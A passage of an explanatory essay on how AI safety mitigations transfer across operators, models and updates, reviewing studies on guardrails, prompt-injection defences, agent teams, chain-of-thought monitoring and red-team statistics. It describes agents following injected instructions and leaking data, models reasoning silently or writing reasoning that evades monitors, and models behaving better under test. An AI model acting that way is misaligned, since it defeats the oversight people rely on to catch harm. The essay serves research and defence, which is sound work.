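Participants could benefit from a model's medical knowledge only if they reported the relevant symptoms, distinguished good suggestions from bad ones and acted on the good ones. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

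Participants were also poor at choosing among the suggestions. The models' responses contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions that participants finally named were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

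The problem resembles the one in Bangladesh, where the programme taught people who often did not control the food. In this experiment, the model had the medical knowledge, but the participant controlled which facts it received and what happened to its advice. A promising principle is that medical knowledge leads to better decisions when whoever has it also gets the relevant facts and can influence what is done. Without those conditions, the principle is too simple for either the mothers or the chatbots.

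Tests without human participants didn't predict these results. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, models sometimes scored over 80% on topics where participants using the same model scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the different medical problems were unrelated to the real participants' scores. A company that tests its assistant only on simulated customers could easily overestimate how well it will serve real ones.

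The experiment took place between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind the best. Newer models may help people more by asking better questions and explaining their advice more clearly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration of model, task and users. On that view, the percentages are weak evidence about a current medical chatbot, but they are a good reason to test one with real people.

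### The same image under different policies

What counts as harmful also depends on the operator. A medical library and a children's website could use the same image guardrail but would want it to block different things. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail to take the operator's written policy as an input along with the image. A guardrail that blocks whatever the current policy forbids could work in both places, while one that always blocks nudity would be wrong for the medical library.

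Their policies conflict, so no single fixed rule could satisfy them all. The medical policy allows images of genitals in an anatomy lesson, but the family policy forbids them. The social media policy allows a nude in an oil painting, but the medical policy makes no exception for art. The medical and social media policies both allow swimwear, which the family policy forbids.

Song and colleagues paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases for testing guardrails. Nearly every image is allowed by some of its policies and forbidden by others. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules turned the majority's answers into a verdict for each policy.

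The main novelty in the training is its use of pairs. Each pair contains the same image twice, once with a policy that forbids it and once with a policy that allows it. Let s be the guardrail's score for "this image breaks the policy". The training adds a penalty of

max(0, m – [s(forbidding policy) – s(allowing policy)]),

where m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears only when the score under the forbidding policy is higher by at least m. A guardrail that ignored the policy would give the image the same score twice and always incur the full penalty m. When the researchers removed this term, the larger guardrail's average F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

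They also introduced a Policy Shift Score, which compares cases that share an image and type of risk but have opposite correct verdicts. A guardrail gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. The table shows this score and ordinary accuracy, first for policies of the kind used in training and then for 12 policies held out of training. Half of the cases are violations, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have 50% accuracy and a Policy Shift Score of zero.

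| System | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Policy Shift Score, familiar | Policy Shift Score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86% | 70% | 74 | 70 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 87% | 61% | 79 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70% | 78% | 45 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 69% | 43 | 48 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52% | 52% | 4 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 52% | 51% | 2 | 1 |

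(Song and colleagues trained only the two PolicyShiftGuard models on the familiar policies, so the distinction means little for the others.)

The existing guardrails at the bottom of the table were almost useless for this task. GuardReasoner's F1 on the familiar policies was 0.64, lower than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging everything. A company that looked only at GuardReasoner's F1 could easily think the guardrail was following the policy.

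PolicyShiftGuard-7B's ability to change its verdict with the policy carried over well to the held-out policies, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. Gemini was more accurate on those policies but took about six seconds per image, compared with a sixth of a second for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. Part of the fall may be due to a different mix of cases, since nudity cases, which are relatively easy for many models, made up 39% of the set with familiar policies but only 7% of the held-out set.

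The held-out policies were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. They covered the same seven types of risk, and Song and colleagues wrote them in the same structured English. A company's own rules could be longer, vaguer or in another language, so the guardrail might do worse on them.

Rules are also hard to write consistently. The social media policy lists medical content as allowed, but the rule that produced its verdicts has no medical exception for exposed genitals. A guardrail could follow the list and still be marked wrong on the test. Human reviewers agreed with the test's verdicts only 88–90% of the time.

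An operator can write a policy about users as well as content, such as one that forbids recommending calorie targets or regular weighing to anyone with a history of eating disorders. But the guardrail could apply that rule only if it had the user's history, and the 17-year-old didn't mention anorexia when she asked about losing weight. Forbidding such advice for everyone would protect her, but it would also keep the advice from the many people for whom it is safe.

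## When the model changes

A company can keep the same users, policy and guardrail and still replace the model behind them. The new model may look much like the old one in ordinary use but work differently inside. Cartwright illustrates the danger with three toasters that do the same job but are probably built differently. Even if adjusting a certain spring stops one of them from burning the bread, the other two might not have that spring.

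Cartwright argues that causal principles depend on the structure beneath them. This structure, which *Underlying Systems* (Cartwright, Munro and Pemberton, 2026) calls the underlying system, consists of the physical, economic, legal and cultural conditions that make a causal process possible and are stable enough to sustain it. For example, a gesture that shows good manners in one culture can offend people in another with different norms.

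If a mitigation works through the model itself, as refusal training does, the underlying system includes the model's internal workings, which can differ between models that behave alike. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that removing the refusal signal had opposite effects in different model families.

Cartwright and colleagues see no clear line between the underlying system and the process it supports. They advise treating a factor as background if it is very unlikely to change, and examining it as part of the process if it might. A school can usually treat the legal system as background, but a company that upgrades its model several times a year can't treat the model that way.

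### One package on 13 models

For a mitigation to carry over from one model to another, the two models need to share only what the mitigation relies on. A gate that holds every payment until a person approves it relies only on the model making its payments through the gated tool. A warning in the system prompt relies on the model following it, which some models do much better than others.

In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a package containing one measure of each kind. They first gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, five simulated tools for jobs such as querying a database and sending messages. The model broke the rules in four of 24 scenarios. In two, it followed malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. In the other two, it sent confidential data outside the organisation and forwarded personnel data under emotional pressure.

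The researchers designed two fixes for these failures. A "firewall" marked everything a tool returned as untrusted data and told the model never to follow instructions inside it. A confirmation gate blocked risky actions, such as sending messages, as if they were waiting for a person's approval. With both in place, Qwen3-8B broke the rules in only one scenario.

Qi and colleagues then applied the same package, unadjusted, to 13 other models in 100 scenarios. They rated each scenario's severity from 1 to 5 and scored each model by dividing the total severity of the scenarios it failed by the total severity of all the scenarios, so a lower score is better. All 13 models improved, 12 of them by at least 0.13, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.481 to zero. A model couldn't reach zero by refusing everything, because refusing a legitimate request also counted as a failure, although the check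 for such refusals was rough.

The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose score fell only from 0.462 to 0.443. It belongs to the same family as the model the researchers designed the package for. The other Qwen model among the 13 had the second-smallest proportional improvement, at 39%, while every other model's score fell by more than half. A company would therefore have been wrong to expect the package to work best on models in the original model's family.

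Qi and colleagues' explanation of Qwen3-32B's result can't be complete. They say the model failed mostly when users directly asked for something forbidden, which the firewall isn't designed to stop. Llama-3.1-70B had much the same pattern of failures, and neither model failed any scenario aimed at hidden instructions, yet Llama's score fell from 0.407 to 0.115.

In the test of Qwen3-8B, and apparently in the larger one, a forbidden action counted as a failure as soon as the model attempted it, even if the gate then blocked it. Blocking therefore couldn't improve the score. The models must have attempted fewer forbidden actions, presumably because of the new instructions in their prompts. So the experiment shows that 12 of 13 models responded well to those instructions, but it provides little evidence about the gate. The gate may have stopped many of Qwen3-32B's attempts without affecting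 that model's score.

The tools and the simulated environment also stayed the same, so the result is useful to a company that is changing only its model. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the package would work in a different domain.

### When the best rule depends on the model

Qi and colleagues compared one package with no package, so they could learn only whether the package helped. A company usually has to choose among several measures, and the best one for its old model may not be the best for its new one. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tested five rules on seven models to see whether the best rule changed from model to model.

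Each test was a game for three copies of the same model. The copies started with different amounts of a resource and had up to three rounds to contribute enough to reach a shared target. If they were still short of the target after the last round, the game eliminated all the remaining players. Under four of the rules, the game also eliminated one player after each earlier round that ended short of the target. Depending on the rule, this was a random player, a player chosen by vote, the poorest player or the richest. Elimination represents penalties that a real system might impose on an agent, such as slowing it down or shutting it off.

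Chen ran 33,924 games across 228 combinations of starting resources and targets. The table shows the average share of players eliminated for four of the models.

| Model | Nobody until the end | Random player | Player chosen by vote | Poorest player | Richest player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
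| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

A developer who tested only Gemini 3 Pro would choose to eliminate the richest player. With Claude Haiku 4.5, that rule was the worst of the five, and waiting until the end would have saved everyone. Across all seven models, eliminating the richest player was the safest rule for one and the least safe for four. Eliminating the poorest instead led to more losses in three models and fewer in the other four.

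However, eliminating the poorest player was never the clear best choice for any model in any of the 228 combinations. This rule eliminated the poorest player in 30–87% of games, which Chen interprets as a universal tendency to target whoever the rule singles out. But the rule removes the poorest player whenever the group falls short, whatever the others intended. Simulated cooperative players who sometimes made random mistakes lost only 4% of their number, so the models' choices explain most of the losses. Even so, those choices may sometimes have reflected stinginess rather than an attempt to target the poorest player.

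The evidence of targeting is better for GPT-5.1. In one-round games, the poorest player was eliminated 81% of the time when players were told whom the rule targeted and 22% of the time when they weren't, although the payoffs were identical. Hiding the target is therefore a possible mitigation, but it worked much less well over three rounds, where the poorest player was still eliminated 65% of the time, because players could work out the rule from the first elimination. When the rule targeted the richest player, hiding this raised losses over three rounds by 29 percentage points, because the richest no longer knew to contribute enough to save themselves. Chen tried this mitigation only on GPT-5.1, a model chosen because targeting was so common there, so the result is poor evidence about the other six models.

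The game is too simple for this table to guide the choice of rules for a real product, but it shows that a measure's rank among the alternatives can change with the model even when everything else stays the same. The finding that held when the model changed was more abstract than those that reversed, and therefore less helpful. It rules out one choice and leaves the developer to test the other four.

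### Five models from one developer

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found large differences even among models from the same developer. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models to see whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The safety score was the share of cases that the program caught. Each team had eight coders and a manager who divided up the work.

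With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program scored about 59 points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12–17 points. So a company couldn't have predicted a model's gap from its capability or from its gap on another task.

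Many natural fixes, including having the agents review each other's work, were unreliable. In the most reliable fix, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, these two measures together brought teams back to roughly the level of a single agent across the models. On the news task, they brought teams within a few points of that level, except with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained. The safety lead alone worked well on the sepsis task with three models but gave uneven results with the other two.

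The combination may be more reliable because its parts work differently. Coders in a team often kept to their own part, and nobody checked whether the whole program was safe. Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to record whether anyone in a run had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts.

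Using two measures that work in different ways is sensible when the model is about to change. If each has an independent 70% chance of working on the new model, there is a 91% chance that at least one will work. Two measures that both rely on the model to follow the same instruction would probably fail together, so the second would add little.

The evidence for these mechanisms is weaker than the percentages suggest. The model that recorded the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it recorded. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other developer's models, which could easily differ from the Claude models more than those differ from one another.

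### Inside and outside the weights

Whether a mitigation remains in place after a change of model also depends on where it is implemented. Refusal training is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. A provider's guardrails, monitoring and bans on abusive accounts stay on the provider's servers, and a company that runs a downloaded model has to replace them itself.

Developers can also build a mitigation into a model's weights by leaving dangerous material out of its training. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after training it without cyberattack material. A model trained to refuse may still have the dangerous knowledge, and a cleverly worded request may extract it. Rewording a request can't retrieve material the model never learned, though a capable model might work some of it out.

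The mitigation still depends on other conditions. An agent that can search the web may find what its developer left out of the training data. Leaving material out helps most when a model's harmful answers come from what it learned in training, as Mistral-7B's mostly did.

A company that uses a model through a provider's servers may not know which mitigations it is relying on. Suppose it sends the model 500 harmful requests and gets only five harmful answers. The model may have refused the rest, or the provider's filter may have blocked many of them. If the company downloads the model and runs it without the filter, the old result could greatly overstate how safe the new product is. Before switching, the company should repeat the test on the downloaded model alone.

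#### Further training

Companies often train a downloaded model further on their own material, such as past conversations with customers. This changes the weights, so it can also change any mitigation stored in them. A guardrail outside the model stays the same, but it may have to catch more if the model now refuses less.

The safety gains in *Beyond Task Completion* and *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* mostly survived further training, but the researchers weren't trying to weaken the mitigation. People who have the weights may want to weaken it, as with the modified Gemma model that David and Gervais tested. A mitigation in the weights therefore protects much better against accidents than against an owner who is determined to remove it.

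Even well-meant training can cause harm that nobody was looking for, as it did in the warm, empathetic models that Bengio and colleagues describe. Its effects can also vary between models, as Nawal and colleagues found with refusal training. The company should therefore test its own trained version, including for harms unrelated to the purpose of the training.

### Visible reasoning in newer models

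An upgrade can also weaken a mitigation outside the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A company can have a second model, called a monitor, read this reasoning and stop the first model if it seems about to do something harmful. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only what a model does and says.

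The written reasoning is a support factor for the monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides this kind of monitoring into a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. Every failure it identifies in the literature breaks at least one condition. When several fail together, the earliest shows where the monitoring first went wrong. This is very close to Cartwright's step-by-step method for checking a causal chain, and it has the same practical benefit of showing what needs fixing, since a better monitor won't help much if the reasoning no longer contains what the monitor needs.

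This support factor is probably weakening. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, has tracked several properties that make models easy to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. A monitor may therefore have less written reasoning to check when it matters. But mathematics problems are only a stand-in for harmful plans, and a model that can leave out its working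 won't necessarily do so in ordinary use.

OpenAI expects the problem to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what that reasoning contains. Better basic training and some design changes improved what models could do without written reasoning. Training by trial and reward, and training on text written by other models, could improve their control over its content. The paper calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

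OpenAI had earlier reported a more reassuring result, that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning and got worse at it with more post-training. The newer finding that some post-training can improve this control doesn't necessarily contradict that result, because the training may have been different. But anyone who took the older result as a lasting fact about language models would have been too confident.

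Cartwright describes an argument from the Chicago School of economics that when governments try to exploit a regularity in people's behaviour, they may change the habits that produced it, and the regularity then disappears. A monitor could fail in the same way if a developer rewarded a model whenever the monitor found nothing wrong. The model might learn to behave better, or it might only learn to write reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, which would make the monitor less useful.

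Even if a company keeps the same monitor, the rate at which it caught harm with the old model may therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will catch with the new one. A monitor that reads only actions, not written reasoning, should lose less in an upgrade, but it may have caught much less to begin with. The company should test its monitor on each new model before relying on it. It should also use some measures that don't depend on the reasoning, such as a limit on how much an agent can pay without approval.

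### Silent updates

All this assumes the company knows when its model has changed. A provider can alter the model, the system prompt, a filter or the way it routes requests without renaming the product, so the company may believe it is still using the system it tested.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at ICML 2026, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. It checked for a clearly identified version of the model that had been evaluated, an identifier showing which version a customer was using, and an explanation of when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests or narrower safety claims. None of the 13 providers met the full standard, so an outsider can't trace a published safety result all the way to the system now in use.

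A published evaluation may show convincingly that a mitigation worked in some version of the system. But if the customer can't tell how that version is related to the one on offer, the evaluation is much weaker evidence, however well it was done. This is a problem for the first premise of the argument that a mitigation that worked in one deployment will work in another.

The auditors also ran four small tests of systems in use. They found that behaviour could vary with the language, over 30 days, and between services that offered DeepSeek V3, so two deployments with the same model name can behave differently. The auditors couldn't tell what caused the differences, because they couldn't match the systems to particular evaluated versions. The audit covered only public documents. Providers may keep better records internally, and a large customer may be able to obtain them by contract.

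A company that can't get this information can still watch for changes by saving a set of requests with the system's answers and sending the same requests again every day. Suppose the system normally gives the same answer to the same request, and an update alters its answers to one request in 100. A random set of 100 requests would have a 63% chance of detecting the update, and a set of 300 would have a 95% chance. The set would have to resemble the company's real traffic, including the rare requests that matter most for safety. If every saved request was about opening hours, a change that affected only the answers to attempted fraud would go unnoticed.

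## What a red-team result or a clean test shows elsewhere

Like a set of saved requests, a safety test can miss problems that are rare or that arise only with kinds of request it doesn't include. A failed test is easier to interpret than a clean one. If a red-teamer gets the old chatbot to write a convincing phishing email, the company knows the chatbot can write one, no matter how many other attempts it refused.

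The company may want to use either kind of result to judge its new assistant. To infer from the chatbot's failure that the assistant will also fail, it must assume that the assistant has the same weakness and that the same attack can reach it. Inferring from the chatbot's clean test that the assistant is safe requires more assumptions, because a claim of safety covers every route to harm, while one route is enough for a failure. The company must assume that any serious harm was common enough to appear in the test, that the scoring would have caught it, that the assistant will receive requests like those in the test, and that it will respond to them as the chatbot did.

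*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. One such test tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Anyone who treats the right answer as evidence about an agent is making two assumptions that are easy to miss. The first is that the model's answers match what it does when it has tools, and the second is that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. An agent may also have to work out from a mass of emails and files that there is any danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that how well such answers predict an agent's behaviour is still an open empirical question.

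### Failures in other models

Red-teaming can provide what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour with no estimate of how common it is. A few examples may be enough. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discuss searching a coding agent's logs for cases where it deleted a database. Such cases will be so few that a person can check each one, so the search should aim to miss as few as possible, even if it raises some false alarms.

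How often a failure found in one model recurs in another varies widely across experiments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% on more vulnerable models.

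A company that moves from a robust model to a weaker one should therefore expect many known failures to carry over. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that successful attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler explanation may be that an attack strong enough to beat the hardest target will usually beat easier ones too. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to others, which may have raised these rates.

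Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the researchers say only that at least half worked again. One failed replay on a new model is therefore poor evidence that the weakness is gone. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on a single try, but only about a 3% chance of failing on all of five independent tries.

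Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found much less recurrence between four generations of Google's Gemma models. An automated search built a varied collection of attacks against each generation. Between 12% and 34% of the attacks in a collection produced harmful answers from the model it was built against, but only 1.4–7.9% did so from the other generations. These percentages aren't comparable with the competition's, because Mitra replayed whole collections, including attacks that had never worked, while Dziemian and colleagues replayed only successful attacks. Still, the collection built against Gemma 3 had a success rate of 34% on that model and 2.4% on Gemma 4, so most of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 evidently failed on Gemma 4.

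This is a little surprising, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, share more of their mistakes than other models do. But that pattern in wrong answers to ordinary questions may not hold for safety failures, and Mitra tested no other developer's models, which might have shared even fewer failures with Gemma. Losing old failures also did not make each generation safer. The search succeeded more often against Gemma 3 (34%) than against Gemma 2 (19%). This held in all three runs on each model, although three runs are too few to establish the difference statistically.

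The evidence closest to the company's problem comes from *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026). In a public contest, people tried to make a simulated bank's payment agent send money to recipients that its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed their attacks on 14 models. Of 2,809 attacks replayed with their full sequence of messages, 73 succeeded against at least one model, 40 of those against more than one, and none against more than five. The full counts imply that an attack that beat one model had a little under a 10% chance of beating any given other model. That figure mostly reflects a single technique, which produced 111 of the 130 successes.

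Uchibeke concludes that a company that switched models to escape a known attack would probably escape it but gain no general protection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition, reported that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and warned that different systems could fail together. Because these estimates differ so much, the company can't assume that an old failure will recur or that it won't. It can find out with little effort by replaying its own known failures several times on the new assistant. If one recurs, the new assistant is vulnerable to that attack. If none does, the company has still learned little about attacks that nobody has tried.

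### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change one's mind. Let the harm rate be the share of prompts that lead to a harmful answer. Suppose it is either p_u, which would be too high, or p_s, which would be acceptable. If the test has n independent prompts, the chance that none leads to harm is (1 – p_u)^n at the higher rate and (1 – p_s)^n at the lower one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio

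Λ = [(1 – p_u)/(1 – p_s)]^n.

To update on a clean result, one multiplies the odds that the rate is too high by Λ. A ratio of 0.1 makes those odds ten times lower, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. To get the ratio down to some target τ, the number of clean prompts must be at least

n = ln τ / ln[(1 – p_u)/(1 – p_s)].

Kaur usually takes the acceptable rate to be half the higher one. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a tenfold update requires 458 prompts (–2.3026 / –0.005038 = 457.1, rounded up). If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it requires 4,602 prompts.

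AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. The table shows what someone should believe after running a test of that size if they initially thought the two rates were equally likely.

| Rates compared | Chance of the higher rate after 520 clean answers | Chance of the higher rate after one harmful answer in 520 | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% | 458 |
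| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% | 46,049 |

In the middle row, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, so 520 clean answers leave the reader almost as unsure as before. In the bottom row, they make practically no difference.

Kaur is right that at a rate of 1%, a clean test is stronger evidence about how often the harm occurs than a single failure is. In the top row, one harmful answer also favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher rate. But that answer would still show the company that its system can produce the harm, which is a separate question. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the harm by 1/ε, or by 20 if ε is 5%. A clean test hardly changes those odds when the harm is rare, because a system that is capable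 of it will usually pass too.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security firm that may benefit if people think existing tests are too small. But the mathematics is simple and the figures above come out the same when recalculated, so the assumptions deserve more scrutiny.

#### Independent trials

Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m – 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153. At a harm rate of 1%, the clean result would then lower the odds about twofold, where the uncorrected formula gives nearly fourteenfold.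 (The correction is only approximate here.)

In the payment contest, Uchibeke also tested a program that checked each payment against the agent's rules before carrying it out. With the check, there were no forbidden payments in 69,297 runs at the levels where the rules allowed some recipients and not others. If every run were independent, one could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.0043%. But the attacks came from only 790 sessions, and counting sessions instead of runs raises that limit nearly 90-fold, to 0.38%. Counting sessions is justified because, without the check, a single session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. Uchibeke, whose company developed the check, reports the higher limit in the paper.

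The same problem affects skilled red-teamers, who adapt each attempt to the last. Kaur therefore counts a campaign of a hundred attempts as one trial, though that trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a team would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a system, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. It would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts to learn as much about a harm with a rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure gives a ratio of only 0.67. So the company should ask how often a red team breaks systems already known to be unsafe and how often it breaks those known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports even the first of these rates.

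### Requests and harms outside the test

The formula applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the test was in English and the assistant's customers mostly write in Spanish, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often the assistant will harm them, unless we assume it is as safe in Spanish as in English. A clean result also gives no upper bound on harm in deployment if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

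Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, prompts within a benchmark scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real messages. This gap is limited evidence against the benchmarks because the real messages came from ordinary use, and most of their writers were not trying to cause harm. As Kaur says, the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check them against.

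The test may also omit a kind of harm altogether. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* argues that developers choose in advance which harms a benchmark covers, and an automated attacker searches only within that list. It may search the list more thoroughly than any person could and still not reveal that a harm is missing from it. The note is responding to studies in which automated red-teaming found more failures than people did, at lower cost. It objects to some readers' conclusion that human testers are becoming dispensable.

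The note draws a parallel with medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so doctors' data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Testing thousands more light-skinned volunteers would not have revealed this difference.

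These examples are more about people left out of testing than about overlooked harms, since everyone already knew that low blood oxygen was dangerous. The note's own experiment has the same limitation. It took its requests from an existing benchmark, so it provides no direct evidence of harms that nobody had listed. The note's cryptography example better illustrates such harms. Academic researchers had concentrated for years on the mathematics of codes, but Ross Anderson's 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and criminals exploiting bank procedures.

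Separate evidence suggests that tests concentrate on harms people already know about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance, while just two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 34% were explicit about which risks they covered. More benchmarks could easily include this information, and a company could then see at once that a benchmark written for chatbots doesn't test for payments to the wrong person.

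Developers can add missing harms to a benchmark after incidents in real use. According to the note, this helps, but databases of AI incidents draw mainly on English-language news. If the assistant sends a Yoruba speaker's money to the wrong account, the people who write the next benchmark may never hear about it.

### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

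The number of answers drawn can decide the result, as in the test of Llama 2. In one comparison, researchers reported that a new attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method on 31%. But they drew 392 answers to each request for the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while they drew only one for the old method. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 – 0.99^392, or 98%. The new method may be better, but we can't tell from this comparison.

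Errors in judging answers can make two systems look different when they are equally harmful. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers to half of all requests, and an automated judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. With the first system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful answers is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. With the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. A company comparing these rates would choose the second system, even though both give harmful answers equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each system.

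A system can get a high attack success rate by answering requests that aren't clearly wrong to answer. One study's list of harmful requests included a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the study's ten requests about politics had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

The choice of judge can affect a result more than anything else. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored the answers to each of five benchmarks' prompts with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. For one set of prompts, one method rated 97% of the answers from 13 models unsafe, while another rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first counted almost any answer as unsafe, and the second required specific harmful details. Similarly, the first version of Mitra's paper counted every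 answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made failures seem to recur in other Gemma generations 6–16 times as often as when Mitra counted only harmful answers.

Even a consistent score may combine several different things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 81 models' results on a benchmark called HarmBench and found that a single tendency to refuse harmful requests couldn't explain them. A statistical model with three tendencies was better than any model with one at predicting results that weren't used to fit it. The three tendencies were refusing direct requests, refusing requests set in a longer context, and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. About a quarter of the benchmark consists of copyright requests, so a model could raise its overall score by refusing to recite song lyrics, without doing anything to prevent fraud.

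### What benchmarks can establish

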